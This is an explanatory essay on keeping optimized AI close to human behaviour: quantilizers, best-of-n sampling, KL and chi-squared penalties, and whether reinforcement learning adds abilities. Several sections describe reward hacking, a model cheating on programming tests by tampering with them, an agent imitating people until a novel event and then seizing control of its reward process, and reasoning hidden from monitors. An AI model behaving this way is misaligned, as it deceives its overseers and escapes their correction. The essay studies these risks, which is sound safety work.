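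In the example with 1,000 actions, the two methods are almost equally likely to pick the disaster. Best-of-10 picks it with probability $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or just under 1 in 100. The methods differ more on ordinary answers. Best-of-10 sometimes returns a mediocre answer because all ten draws may be poor, while a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ always picks from the top tenth. When ties are negligible, the quantilizer's answer outscores a fresh draw from the base model 95% of the time, compared with 91% for best-of-10. Best-of-10 stays closer to the base model on average, with a KL divergence of at most 1.40, compared with 2.30 for the quantilizer.

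Repeated use multiplies the limit here as well. Picking the best of ten whole answers makes no answer more than ten times as likely, but an agent that picks the best of ten at each of three steps can make a particular sequence up to 1,000 times as likely.

Developers have the same difficulty choosing $n$ as choosing $q$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that best-of-n can do as well as any method if the developer chooses $n$ well and the base model gives good answers often enough, but suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is too large. A limit of 512 times is weak protection, and accuracy had already fallen at that setting in tests by Yu and colleagues. Khalaf and colleagues propose drawing a random number of answers instead of a fixed one. This closely approximates the best trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, and the developer has to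 set only the average number of draws.

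## Does a penalty for leaving human-like behaviour hold?

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning have mostly used a KL penalty instead, which limits how far the model departs from its base model on average. That average can stay small even if the model starts doing something the base model would almost never do.

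### Reward minus a penalty

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer starts with a base model that predicts human text and asks people to judge its answers. A reward model learns to predict these judgements, and the language model then trains on the scores it gives to new answers. The objective, as set out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

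where $y$ is a complete answer, $r(y)$ is its reward, $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence adds up word by word. If the model in training gives the next word a probability of 0.5 and the base model gives it 0.1, choosing that word adds ln 5, or 1.61. With $\beta = 0$, the base model drops out of the objective, and the model may lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

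The penalty also guards against errors in the reward. The reward model is most reliable on answers like the base model's, because people judged similar answers to train it. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that as a model moved away from its base model, the true reward rose at first and then fell. A penalty of the right size should stop the model before the true reward starts to fall.

### A switch that costs little

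Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this protection is unreliable when the base model only predicts how people the developer trusts would behave. Cohen and Hutter, who both worked on the paper, defend pure imitation as probably safe, but the paper concerns the reinforcement learning that developers add on top of imitation.

A policy that stays close to a model of a person won't necessarily stay close to the person. Suppose the physician would never give ten times the normal insulin dose. An imitator can't rule out that dose, so it assigns it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The physician's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001, which is excellent by the standard used in training. A policy identical to the imitator has no divergence from it, but its divergence from the physician is infinite because it sometimes gives a dose the physician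 never would.

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that averages the predictions of many programs, weighted by the Solomonoff prior, which favours short ones. Write $K(x)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $x$. Suppose an event $E$ occurs that has never happened before, and let $v$ be any level of reward below the best the agent could expect. Cohen and colleagues proved that some policy expects to earn more than $v$ while its total divergence from the imitator, over the rest of its life, is at most

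$$K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi)+d \quad\text{bits}.$$

Here $U$ is the function that adds up the reward, $\xi$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant that covers the code for searching through policies.

The proof adds an instruction to each program the imitator considers, telling it to behave as before until $E$ happens, then search for a policy that earns more than $v$ and follow it. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the altered program starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. The two programs make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so no demonstration recorded before then can lower the altered program's weight relative to the original's. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of about one in a million to the demonstrator starting to maximise reward.

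A policy that always makes this switch has a divergence of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give). The switch adds this divergence only once, however long the policy runs afterwards. If $\beta$ is 1 and the switch gains 0.1 of reward per step, the total gain exceeds the penalty after 139 steps.

The imitator leaves this opening because it has no examples of what the demonstrator does in the new situation. It should therefore treat many behaviours as possible, and it is especially unlikely to rule out simple ones. Reinforcement learning can then find whichever of them earns the most reward and make it the agent's normal behaviour. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could secure maximal reward permanently by taking control of the process that sets its reward. It could act like the humans it copies until something new happens and then take control, even if none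 of those humans ever would.

More demonstrations barely help, because they affect the bound only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such function, the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data, rises by only 1 in base 2 when a million records become a trillion, and the complexity eventually grows even more slowly. Similarly, self-driving cars keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

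How much this matters in practice depends on the length of the added code. Cohen and colleagues describe $d$ as small, but a program that searches through policies would surely need more than 20 bits. If the whole instruction took 1,000 bits, the bound would be 693 nats, and the switch would need about 6,900 steps to offset that amount. The theorem would then be a reason for concern about agents that run for a long time under a loose limit, but would have no bearing on a lifetime budget of 20 nats.

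### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. A policy built on Mixtral played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. After each of the student's replies, a program that rates the sentiment of text gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1. The conversation ended after 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

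A penalty of fixed strength was hard to tune. Either the teacher found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher never started to learn. The researchers therefore designed a network that could not exceed a set total divergence per conversation. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

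The teachers learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and a conversation has room for many empty replies. Silence was unlikely at first, so the first few empty turns used much of the teacher's allowed divergence from the base model. After that, the base model predicted more silence, and continuing added very little divergence. With 20 nats of allowed divergence, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more rewards. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough left to change the spacing and kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

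A policy within 10 nats of the base model can always do something that the base model does only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy playing the teacher was within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people the model imitates.

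They then used GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of pairs in which GPT-3.5 chose the teacher with the larger budget, counting the base model as having a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Larger budget judged better | Larger budget judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
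| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Making conversations longer while keeping the same total budget did not weaken the effect. The average divergence per token fell, but empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A developer who monitors only the average per token could therefore miss a lasting change in behaviour.

The experiment shows that total divergence can stay small even when behaviour changes in a large, simple way. It doesn't confirm the theory's claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple because it is near-optimal, since silence is simple for other reasons. The teachers also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not a Solomonoff predictor. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the base model and the reinforcement learning were too weak to show the full failure. The harm was a rude and useless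 teacher, and giving no reward for empty replies would probably have prevented it. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure.

### Rare but enormous errors

The teacher's reward could never exceed 1 per reply. If a reward has no upper limit, a policy may not even need to change its usual behaviour. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the error is extremely large. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in $x$. Extreme values are rare in such a distribution, but much more common than under a bell curve.

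Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. The base model then produces an error above 100 once in 10,000 answers. A policy that does so once in 100 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by at least 1 at a divergence of 0.036. A policy that instead produces errors above 10,000 once in 10,000 answers also gains at least 1, but at a divergence of 0.0008. With ever rarer and larger errors, a policy can raise the average proxy reward by any amount with almost no divergence, while the true reward stays the same.

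The same trick fails when errors are light-tailed. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that produces an error above 100 once in 100 answers has a divergence of about 50. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the best policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

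They then examined two real reward models. One of them, Starling 7B, gave scores that looked light-tailed on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. A search for texts that Starling would overrate found one with a score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, at a divergence of 13.35 nats.

The reward models of 2024 did not seem to have this weakness, although light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. Training might also never find the policies in the theorem, and an upper limit on the reward rules them out. But the reassuring result for light tails assumes that errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why training on faulty rewards has worked as well as it has.

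### Penalising the situations a system reaches

Many small changes in action can add up to a large change in results. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the physician at every dose stays close to the physician's actions, but after a few days the patient's blood sugar may be far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in how often the policy and the base policy reach each situation and take each action there, a distribution called the occupancy measure. They also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

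$$\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\mu}{\mu_0}-1\right],$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu_0$ are the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy. If the physician doubles the dose in 1% of cases, a policy that always doubles it has a chi-squared divergence of 99, compared with a KL divergence of 4.61.

This measure comes with a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each improvement in standard deviations under that policy. Then

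$$\text{true improvement}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy improvement}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, a proxy improvement of one standard deviation guarantees a true improvement of at least half a standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that almost none of the penalties that apply only to actions can give such a guarantee.

The table shows the median true reward in three simulated tasks, where higher is better.

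| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the disaster in all three tasks, but in two of them the policy was hardly better than the base policy, or slightly worse. The new penalty achieved most of the possible improvement in insulin dosing but little of it in the pandemic task. These results use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward, and a developer wouldn't have the true reward to choose by. The new method also needs a second network to estimate the divergence, which can't be calculated directly.

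For a chatbot that gives one reply and stops, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, because an early action affects which situations the model faces later.

The choice of distance measure matters a great deal for rare behaviour. Suppose the base model would carry out a harmful plan once in a million runs. For each measure, we can calculate how far a quantilizer that ranks whole runs with $q = 0.1$ is from the base model. The table shows how often a policy could carry out the plan if a developer allowed it the same distance and nothing else changed.

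| What the developer limits | Limit | Most often the policy could carry out the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance (the amount of probability moved) | 0.9 | 90% of runs |
| KL divergence | 2.30 | 20% of runs |
| Chi-squared divergence | 9 | 0.3% of runs |
| How many times likelier any run can become | 10 | 0.001% of runs |

Cohen and colleagues reject total variation distance because, under it, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of a trusted person. The last row is the quantilizer's own limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a LessWrong post, notes that a cap of this kind still gives a positive result when errors are heavy-tailed. This limit is also the most restrictive, so it would block a rare but excellent plan as firmly as a harmful one.

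### Reward hacking in best-of-n sampling

Yu and colleagues propose a method called caution to prevent the decline in accuracy they had measured in best-of-n sampling. It applies pessimism to each answer. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. It predicts badly on unusual ones, and the method subtracts this prediction error from the answer's score. The table gives accuracy at $n = 512$.

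| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Although the small network was trained only on answers to grade-school problems, it helped on all three tests. On the two harder tests, the best strategy was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical answer, so selecting by the reward model's score did more harm than good.

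Khalaf and colleagues look for the number of sampled answers at which true reward peaks. Their procedure, HedgeTune, needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, but only once. They also pick the answer at random, giving answers with higher proxy scores a greater chance. In a test where the proxy was misleading only among the top 5% of answers, this weighted choice gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n when there were around 50 or more answers.

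*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines how common the problem is. When the highest-scoring of 64 answers is selected, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so a reward model can be accurate on average and still fail among the answers likely to be selected. The study covered 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers per question. In six combinations, all involving programming, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average. For three of the reward models, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs had a success rate 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points lower than picking one at random.

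In those six combinations, limiting the number of answers raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using 32. The limit was chosen on half the data and tested on the other half. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was under one point. In a separate mathematics test, Gui and colleagues used four reward models to score up to 256 answers from a Qwen model and found no clear decline under normal conditions. The sharp fall that Yu and colleagues measured therefore seems to depend on the reward model and the task.

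One of the three harmful reward models was Starling-7B, although Kwa and colleagues had found light-tailed scores in a Starling model of that size. Gui and colleagues explain that these findings are compatible because the spread of the scores doesn't reveal whether the highest-scoring answers are good. If errors are larger for bad answers, even errors that follow a bell curve can make selection worse than choosing at random. Testing with few answers also can't show that selecting from many is safe, because a fault confined to the top thousandth of scores has little effect until the number of answers approaches 1,000.

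### Staying close without a penalty

Forbidding exploration can move a system further from its base model, which is a problem if that distance is what makes a system dangerous. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating supplied answers, and others by on-policy reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty. At the same level of skill on the new task, the reinforcement-learning copies had moved less far from the original and kept more of their other abilities.

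On-policy training can strengthen only what the model already does. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only its successes gives 75% A and 25% B, at a divergence of 0.92 from the original model, the smallest possible for a policy that always succeeds. Training the model to imitate a demonstrator who always writes B would produce a divergence of 2.30. If the demonstrator always wrote a correct answer that the model gives once in 10,000 attempts, the divergence would be 9.2. Shenfeld and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the successful policy closest to the original, among those the model can represent.

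In further experiments, the source of the examples seemed to matter more than the algorithm. Training the model on only its own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning, while an offline method that also used wrong answers gave results similar to ordinary fine-tuning. In a small image-recognition task, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to the model's existing behaviour, and fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

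The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in that small task and 71% in the language models. Nobody has established whether the pattern holds for the largest models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning moved models less and caused less forgetting, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and models that diverged more did not always forget more.

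These studies measured lost abilities, not harmful behaviour, and the successful policy closest to the original model can be dishonest. Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly in 1% of attempts and passes by cheating in 3%. The closest policy that always passes keeps this ratio, so it cheats 75% of the time, and its divergence from the original model is 3.2 nats. Training on human demonstrations of honest solutions might move the model further but leave it safer. The studies do undermine the assumption that a model trained without trial and error must end up closer to where it started.

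### How developers use the penalty now

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models trained with a KL penalty. That is no longer true of published methods. *DAPO* drops the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a leading open model, includes it in the training objective, but the developers vary its strength by subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics.

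The usual argument for dropping the penalty is that a program can check the answers. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty keeps a model within the range of behaviour where a learned reward model is reliable, so it may be unnecessary when there is no learned reward model. This is convincing for a sum with one right answer, but weaker for programming, where a model can pass the tests by tampering with them.

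Other developers keep the penalty because training works better with it. According to *APO* (2025), a model that handled both images and text learned to reason faster without the penalty, but its reasoning later deteriorated and it did worse on general tests. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made a common reinforcement learning algorithm collapse when rewards were rare. That penalty kept each model close to a recent copy of itself, and the models had started from scratch, so it stabilised learning without tying them to human behaviour. None of these reports shows what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do when they train their leading models.

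## What does staying within human data cost?

A system that stays close to human behaviour rarely takes actions that humans rarely take, even excellent ones. Suppose people would produce a certain proof once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that ranks whole proofs can make that proof at most 100 times more likely, so it would produce it at most once in ten million attempts.

A developer could run the quantilizer ten million times, which at best gives a 63% chance of getting the proof at least once. The developer would then have to find it among ten million candidates. A checking program can do this almost without error for a formal proof, but no such program exists for a business plan. If a reviewer wrongly approves one bad plan in a million, then ten million attempts yield about ten approved bad plans for every good one.

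Exploration can improve these odds by building up ability in stages. If the proof takes nine steps and a person has a one in ten chance of finding each, the chance of finding all nine is one in a billion. A learner rewarded only for the complete proof has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding even once in a million attempts. But if it can practise the steps separately on easier problems until it gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the proof 39% of the time.

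### Games

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict the moves of strong human players and then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and trained without any human games. It won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design solely on predicting human moves. That network predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

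Go is close to the best case for exploration. The rules give a perfect simulator, the reward is exactly what the designers want, and losing a game hurts nobody. Avoiding exploration therefore meant much weaker play in a setting where exploration posed little safety risk.

Imitators can also outplay the people they copy. In 2024, Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games between players rated 1,000 or lower. When it nearly always chose the move it assigned the highest probability, it played well above that level, an effect they called transcendence. If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% split evenly among six worse ones, an imitator that copies these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that picks the most common move always finds it. But if most players make the same mistake, the second imitator always makes it. The effect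 disappeared when the players in the data were rated up to 1,500, apparently because their mistakes varied less.

Offline reinforcement learning can also outperform its demonstrators by combining the good parts of different records. These methods remove mistakes and recombine what people already do, which helps a lot in long tasks. A person with a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 100 steps completes the task without a mistake 37% of the time, while an imitator that makes no mistakes does so every time. Staying within human data therefore sacrifices little performance where people know what to do but do it unreliably. It sacrifices much more where nobody knows what to do, or where a machine has to learn by practice what its body can do, as the laundry-folding robots did.

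### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The company applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, mostly by rewarding answers that a program could check. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model's success rate on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

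The base model might already have been able to solve many of those problems, but too rarely for anyone to notice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is $1-(1-p)^k$.

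Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 47.5%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and found that the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

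Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, which it got right in fewer than 5% of attempts. In 24 of them, at least one attempt reached the answer by correct reasoning. Base models also overtook trained ones in programming, where guessing is much harder because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

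Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems it could solve. A developer who forbids exploration can still use imitation, but the new model then learns from whatever exploration the stronger model did.

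The developers of ProRL, a longer training procedure published the same year, disagreed. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling.

Studies from 2026 suggest that both sides were partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training, counting each as solvable if the model got it right at least once in 256 attempts. Some initially unsolvable problems became solvable, but others stopped being solvable as training continued, so the total can fall even when the model learns to solve new problems. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, it outperformed its base model on difficult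 benchmarks, even with 256 attempts.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives a similar explanation. Training left the model's internal representations largely unchanged, so most of the improvement came on easy problems. The model did learn to solve some hard problems, but it lost the ability to solve some easy ones. The paper argues that this is why the total number of solvable problems can rise on unfamiliar tasks, where the model loses little, and fall on subjects it has trained on heavily. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) also found that training changed a model's outputs more than its internal workings, although it looked only at how models represent errors in arithmetic.

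The new abilities seem to come from combining old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps the model can already do, then combines them into chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce, much like the nine-step proof. However, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do and may bring out new behaviour at the edge of its ability.

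On problems well within a base model's reach, a developer who gives up reinforcement learning mainly loses reliability, and more attempts can make up for some of that. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time needs 50 attempts on average, which is practical when a program can recognise the right answer. Without such a program, the developer has to pick the best answer with a fallible reward model, and picking from many answers this way can cause reward hacking even without exploration.

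### How little a reward teaches

Reinforcement learning gets these gains from very little information. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated how little in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). A model that trains by predicting text gets some information from every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model that has already learned a lot can mostly guess the next one, so Ord puts the useful information at about 3 bits per token. As a check, he notes that GPT-4 had room to store roughly 3 bits for each token in its training data.

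A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is. It provides a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time, because at any other success rate the result is more predictable. At a success rate of 1%, an attempt yields 0.08 bits on average, and at one in a billion it yields about 0.00000003 bits.

An attempt at a hard mathematics problem might take 10,000 tokens, which gives at most 0.0001 bits of information per token. Ord guesses that a software task that takes a person an hour or two would take a million tokens, which gives a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model a thousand to a million times less information than an hour of predicting text.

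These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord lists reasons to give them less weight. Developers can award partial credit, which provides more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since whether a program works matters more than the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Reinforcement learning has clearly improved models despite its inefficiency.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's Go and Atari programs passed the human range without slowing down, but the Go program couldn't have played even noughts and crosses. Predicting text gives a model some ability in everything people write about, though Ord expects progress to slow near the top of the human range, where there are no better examples to copy. If he is right, a model trained only by prediction keeps most of its breadth but loses its greatest strengths in the subjects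 its developer would have chosen for extra training.

### Better prediction

When Ord wrote in October 2025, developers had made little recent progress by scaling up prediction. OpenAI's models have since become much better at prediction, which is usually measured by the loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives some probability to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, averaged over every token in a test set, so a lower loss means better prediction.

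overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of OpenAI's figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. In terms of the typical probability given to the right token, that is a rise from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is about seven times as fast.

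This pace may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for two years. On this reading, the company applied two years of accumulated research at once and had spare computing power to use. Ord suspects a measurement error, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this, though the test set is small. It also consists of OpenAI's own code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did.

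But even a one-off improvement would leave developers with much better base models than they had in 2025. Some of the long-term progress also comes from better data, which requires no exploration. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved through collecting more of the web and extracting and filtering text more carefully.

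The mathematical results show that a system starting from human text can produce work no human had demonstrated. One is a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. gw guesses the solution came from GPT-6.2 Astra or an unreleased OpenAI model with the same base.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives most of the credit for modern AI to prediction. He writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Better prediction may have been necessary for the proofs, but a base model might not have found them by itself. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes reinforcement learning in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write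 code, among other things.

### What prediction alone would have missed

OpenAI's older models allow a rough estimate of how much reinforcement learning adds to a given base model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures that Kaplan used. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
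|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5's larger pretraining run lowered its loss by about 0.027 and raised its score 10 points above GPT-4o's.

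If those 10 points all came from better prediction, and further improvements brought gains at the same rate, a model trained only on prediction would match o3 at a loss of about 0.84. Reaching that loss from GPT-4o would have taken 2.7 years at OpenAI's earlier pace, but less than five months at the pace of 2026. The calculation rests on a single pair of models, and the relationship may not be linear, but it suggests that faster progress in prediction could greatly shorten the delay from giving up reinforcement learning.

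The delay would still change over time, because methods other than pretraining keep improving too. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models predicted text equally well, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. Slightly more than half of the progress (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%) therefore came from outside pretraining. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured prediction on web text instead of code, so the choice of test set in OpenAI's data is less of a concern.

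That half includes every improvement outside pretraining, such as better supervised training and more time to think before answering, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of it. Improvements outside pretraining made up a larger share at OpenAI for a while. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A company that trained only by prediction would have missed most of that progress.

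### Comparing systems of equal capability

If a model trained without reinforcement learning is also weaker, it may be safer simply because it can do less. People disagree about whether training with or without reinforcement learning would produce the safer model if both models were equally capable.

*AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* argues for prediction over open-ended reinforcement learning. A language model that learns to mimic human writing is under little pressure to surpass human ability. When a developer chains many calls to such a model to solve a harder problem, each call is still aimed only at producing a good next token, and people can read the steps in between. Open-ended reinforcement learning rewards a model for planning ahead and getting results by any means that work, so human ability is no longer a natural stopping point. The essay accepts training on human feedback to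 make a model more helpful, as long as the training doesn't greatly increase the model's capabilities.

Critics reply that a developer who gives up reinforcement learning would need a much more capable base model to do the same job. Matching o3's usefulness through prediction alone would require a base model that knew more and reasoned better than o3's own. If most of the risk comes from the base model's capability, giving up reinforcement learning could increase the danger. Better prediction also brings a risk because models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, as Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

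Some dangerous skills are also necessary for useful work. A system that manages a month-long project has to make plans, notice when they fail and have some idea of its own abilities. Without reinforcement learning, it has to learn these skills from human examples or follow instructions that spell them out. Prediction may still give it a more human version of them, with fewer strategies that its developers would never have thought of.

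Kaplan leans toward prediction. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. In response, Kaplan objected that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

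The incidents are evidence that reinforcement learning with faulty rewards is dangerous, but they don't show that prediction is safer at equal capability. In the OpenAI study, lower loss improved the reasoning a model does without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on AI-written data could give a model more control over its written reasoning. Either effect could make a model harder to monitor, so it isn't clear that replacing one kind of training with the other would help.

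A more direct test would build two systems with the same capability score, one with a stronger base model and the other with more reinforcement learning, then compare how often each misbehaves and how well it evades monitoring. The result could depend on the capability level, because the system with the stronger base model can mostly copy people only at levels they commonly reach. Far above those levels it has to extrapolate, which weakens the argument that it is safe because it resembles people.

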